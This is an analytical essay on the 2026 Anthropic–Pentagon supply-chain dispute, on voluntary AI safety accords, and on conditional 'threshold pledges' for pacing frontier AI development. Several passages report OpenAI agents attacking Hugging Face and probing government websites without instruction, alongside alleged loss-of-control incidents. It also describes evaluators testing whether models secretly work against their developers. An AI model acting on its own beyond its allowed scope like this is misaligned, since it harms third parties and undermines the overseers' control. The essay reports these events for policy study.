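The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

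In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no legal difference. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

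The majority's reasoning is hard to confine to Anthropic, because other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but the government admitted that this is equally true of Claude's rivals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. Katsas's worry about a system failing in combat is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop relying on Claude, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it to draft a report.

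On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. The surviving label lasts until the secretary changes or ends it in writing, according to the company's petition to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

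### Why the threat failed

The Pentagon contract was worth an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic says it had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so losing the contract was unlikely to change its position. The wider penalties were a much greater threat. Anthropic told the California court that full enforcement could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, but even a much lower one would exceed the value of the contract.

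However, Anthropic could hope that judges would block the wider penalties, and Lin did so only 17 days after the company sued. Anthropic also said that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a retreat a month later would have embarrassed him in front of employees and customers. Hegseth had committed himself too, by ordering the new clause into every AI contract, so in Schelling's terms both men had bound themselves to incompatible demands.

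The threats were also inconsistent, as Amodei pointed out. The supply chain label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to it. The government never used the act against Anthropic, although an order to supply Claude under the act was the only threat that could have given the Pentagon what it wanted without the company's consent.

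The government's assurance was also weak, an example of the assurance dilemma. The government told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have been enough to spare Anthropic the penalties. She may have read too much into a legal argument made months after Hegseth's ultimatum, which clearly implied that acceptance would be enough. Still, a company that suspected its government would distrust it even after it accepted would have less reason to give in.

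### Why refusing cost Anthropic the contract

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Whether the Pentagon should accept Anthropic's limits depends on its best alternative. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon without limits and 95 with them. If the best alternative is worth 60, the Pentagon should accept the limits. If a rival offers an unrestricted model worth 97, the Pentagon should switch.

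The comparison is less clear if the rival's model has limits of its own. In a leaked memo in the court record, Amodei told employees that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position if those companies had refused the same uses, which is why pledges tied to competitors' conduct are attractive.

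The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. The Washington Post reported on 4 March that the Pentagon was using Claude in the war against Iran (Hendrix 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month transition, although Amodei had already promised to keep the models available for as long as the Pentagon needed them. By promising this, he gave up the company's best short-term leverage. That was probably sensible, because withdrawing Claude during a war would have supported the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

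The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court was less troubled by the continued cooperation, which it described as limited.

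The penalties may have been more useful as a warning to others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Henderson wrote that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". The threat failed against its original target, but the government will still have gained something from it if other developers give in quietly.

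In June 2026 the government also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them after 18 days. Such controls threaten a developer's foreign sales, so they can hurt a company that has already lost its defence contracts. They also cut off foreign customers who have done nothing wrong, some probably in allied countries. The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic had satisfied the government or that officials had changed their minds.

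### Voluntary promises, 2023 and 2026

The White House has also obtained promises from AI companies without threatening any of them individually. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to let outside experts help test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments were to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so the companies could present them as evidence that new laws were not urgent.

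Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour, and a company has good reason to keep some security measures secret. But if outsiders cannot check a promise, the government has little basis for complaint when a company breaks it. An earlier MIT Technology Review article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), found better testing and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability.

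Trump obtained a second set of promises on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei signed it alongside leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking into other systems.

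| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Experts help test models before release | An external auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, in reports on each major model | A committee of the company's board |
| Dates | None for most promises | None at first, then deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
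| Legal force | None | None |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord says that the companies will meet to agree on standards and that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The companies also said they were committed to the steps whether or not any law required them. The accord is not a conditional commitment, since no company's promise depends on what the government or the other signatories do. The government made no explicit concession in return, though Trump's preference for what he called "self-policing" was valuable to companies facing calls for regulation.

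Implementation began slowly. On 3 December the six companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed that by 31 December they would have an internal team and an external auditor in place and announce a process for implementing their controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These dates improve on the original text because the public can see whether a company has announced an auditor, though it may never learn what the auditor found.

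### What companies can use against governments

A company can threaten to withhold its next model. This threat is serious if the government has no good substitute, as the interest in Mythos suggests. Anthropic seems not to have made it. The company briefed officials on Mythos before letting anyone outside use the model, then put substantial resources into securing critical software at no charge to national security customers. This may have improved its relations with civilian agencies, but the Pentagon kept its label on the company. The threat is limited because a developer cannot recall a model it has already delivered, and a government might respond by invoking the Defense Production Act.

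A developer's threat to move abroad is less believable. A frontier developer could register a new headquarters in another country fairly easily, but it would have trouble moving its staff and data centres, and American export controls would still apply to the chips it needed. Leaving a single market is easier, though it means giving up customers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

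Litigation worked better for Anthropic, but only against the wider penalties. It stopped Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order that contractors drop the company. No court ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. A lawsuit can therefore protect a company from punishment without making the government willing to buy from it. Lawsuits also take time. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work for months before it lost the case.

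Public opinion is harder to assess. Anthropic counted 15 outside briefs in the appeal in its petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Retired military officers, former judges, technology trade groups and Catholic theologians supported the company. The former CIA director Leon Panetta later urged the full court to rehear the case (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). This support made it harder to portray Anthropic as an enemy of the armed forces, but it did not persuade two of the three appeal judges. Publicity was also risky. Michael complained in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government had punished the company largely for speaking out.

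## Pledges that depend on what competing AI companies do

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract partly because OpenAI was willing to take its place. A company that slows its AI development has a similar problem, since its rivals can use the time to overtake it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described a growing view among American AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could slow down alone without being overtaken. One possible answer is a threshold pledge, which binds a company only if enough others join.

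### How a threshold pledge works

Suppose five companies are developing frontier models. Slowing down lowers a company's payoff by 6. Each company that slows makes a serious accident less likely, which adds 2 to the payoff of each of the five. If *k* companies slow, each of them gets 2*k* − 6 and each of the others gets 2*k*.

| Companies that slow | Each one that slows gets | Each one that races gets |
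|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | – |

A company that slows loses 6 and gains only 2 from its own restraint, so it would do better by racing, no matter what the others do. If all five race, they each get 0 instead of the 4 they would each get if they all slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

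A pledge that takes effect only if all five companies sign removes the danger of slowing alone. A company that signs gets 4 if the others sign too. If any of them refuses, it gets 0, as it would have without the pledge. But any one company can block the deal. A company desperate to catch up might put what it would lose by slowing at 12, so the deal would leave it with −2 and it would refuse. A company that would gain from the deal might also hold out for a bribe.

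If the pledge needs only four of the five companies, no single company can block it, but a company gains by staying out when the other four sign. The four signers get 2 each, while the fifth gets 8 and would get only 4 by joining. None of the four wants to leave, because the pledge would lapse and the company that left would get 0. However, each company would prefer to be the one outside. If they decide separately, one stable outcome is for each to sign with a probability of two-thirds, and the pledge then takes effect only about 46 per cent of the time.

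A penalty of more than 4 for staying out would solve this, and a government could impose one by withholding contracts. The four companies could also agree that their pledge lapses if the fifth has not joined within, say, six months, which would make the fifth company's advantage temporary.

The example assumes that slowing down hurts a company equally whatever its rivals do. In practice, much of the harm comes from falling behind rivals, so it shrinks as more of them slow. This makes a joint slowdown more attractive than it looks in the table, but it also increases what a company can gain by racing while the others wait. Each company would need some form of inspection to know whether the others had slowed.

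*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have companies pause after a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, share an auditor and all pause if one member's model fails its tests, or pause because the law requires it. The shared auditor is a useful addition to a threshold pledge because it takes the decision away from companies that would rather not pause.

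### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early pledge that depends on a rival's progress. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Separate agreements would settle the details, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

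The promise in OpenAI's Charter was ambitious because it would have required the company to stop competing. But it named no outside judge, so OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was close enough to building AGI and had good enough values. A company that wants to keep competing can usually find fault with a rival's values. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer included the promise, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

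In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. An internal group advises on safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

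Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its weak point is the test of overall risk. Once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little risk and a third even less, so several companies could each pass the test honestly while safeguards fell across the industry.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a more general condition. Its February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many would have to do so, and it left the judgement to Google.

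Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause is therefore least likely in a close race, when companies are also under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic itself judges the size of its lead.

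| Text | Condition | Consequence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI stops competing and helps | OpenAI, since the text names nobody else |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | OpenAI's management |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Google may not adopt them either | Google |
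| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Anthropic has no significant lead | Anthropic need not pause | Anthropic |

None of these is a threshold pledge. Apart from the Charter, they excuse a company from doing something when its rivals are careless or close behind, but do not commit it to slowing down if its rivals agree to do the same.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It said that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out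 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

The US government could already slow a single company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was forced to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after officials reviewed the model's capabilities. Slowing one company does not solve the five-company problem, because the company that waits still loses ground to the others.

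By September some leaders wanted to start. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

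1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

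Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and give them access similar to employees'. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, supported Amodei too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect users but would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began.

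On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the overall pace. The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a law would prevent the fifth company from staying out. Representative Greg Casar thought the proposal too weak and called for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, under a bill he has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders.

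The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

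A numerical score for how well a model predicts text is easier to put in a pledge than a phrase like "high-risk system". OpenAI published its own scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. But the score depends on which text the model has to predict, so companies would need to use the same test. They would also have to trust each other to report their best model. The score also doesn't measure how well a model can act on its own, the ability that alarmed people in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI proposed using the score alongside other evaluations.

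### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace. They are the corporate equivalent of inspection rights, and they have raised the same conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found between states. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

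Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content. Two other evaluators have more limited access so far.

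OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently.

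Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. They give assessors only what each evaluation needs, which supports his view. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

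It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered. Amodei believes that careful companies can start a "race to the top", because job candidates and customers prefer them and rivals then copy their practices. In the five-company example, a company would benefit from slowing alone if doing so attracted staff and customers worth more than 4. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. Altman's pledge on the day of the essay supports Amodei's view, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the accord and from its own incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

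Evaluators could make a threshold pledge easier to keep. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing technical secrets. Neither company has announced that METR will do this.

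The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises doubts about independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* pointed out that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but rivals asked to slow down because of those findings might prefer an evaluator they had helped choose.

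### Who has slowed down so far

The slowdowns of 2026 did not depend on what rivals did. OpenAI paused parts of its development in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, and OpenAI said it came "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses to avoid another accident of its own can resume when it trusts its safeguards, whether or not other companies have paused.

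Anthropic's delay was more fully voluntary. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said the top American companies are often only a few months apart, while the American lead over China is generally six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a six-month one. A short delay therefore puts Anthropic's position against OpenAI at much greater risk than America's position against China, and an agreement between American companies would remove most of the risk to Anthropic.

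Such an agreement might not need all five companies at first. Alberto Romero argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, a pledge between those two could slow the most advanced work. But it would last only as long as their lead, and each month of slowing would shorten that lead.

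### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they condemn some automatically, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could put a joint slowdown in this group, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would seem to carry much less legal risk. Existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers pacing agreements.

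Antitrust law poses a problem for threshold pledges, because their purpose is to make companies slow down together. A company could try to avoid this problem by announcing its own policy without consulting anyone. But if the company promised to slow down only if its competitors did, a court might see the announcement as an invitation to collude.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Two days later, Altman said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law (*The Free Press Journal's We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). The two statements are compatible because Altman was talking mainly about steps a company can take alone. OpenAI, for example, had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that a planned training run is safe, before large runs. An agreed limit on how fast everyone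 trains would require companies to coordinate.

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. The American Conservative objects that the rules would still create a cartel in practice, because established companies can afford evaluators and audits while new ones cannot. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from most of this burden, but it is harder to keep a limit on progress from favoring whichever companies are ahead when it starts.

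### Are conditional pledges just excuses?

Critics can argue that an "if others do" clause lets a company sound careful while doing what it would have done anyway. They have good grounds in the companies' texts, which let each company decide whether its own condition has been met. With many developers in the industry, one will nearly always be careless enough to provide an excuse. A company that expects its rivals never to agree can also promise a great deal without expecting to have to follow through.

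The usual reply is that companies abandon unconditional pledges under competition. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge under competitive pressure in early 2026, and OpenAI's new principles omit its promise to step aside. A company that kept such a pledge while others raced might also lose its influence over how the most powerful models are built, leaving less careful companies in the lead.

This reply justifies having a condition, but it doesn't justify making the condition vague or letting the company decide when it is met. Companies are also less helpless than the reply implies. OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted delays of weeks without any promise from their rivals, although a year's delay would be much harder for a company to accept alone.

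In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A pause that included those states would address that concern but not his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those reasons are enough on their own, no action by a rival would lead him to support a pause.

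Companies could make their pledges easier to test by naming the rivals that must join, the limit that would then apply, the date it would start, and an outsider to judge compliance. None of the four company texts does this, and neither do the public proposals Amodei and OpenAI made in 2026.
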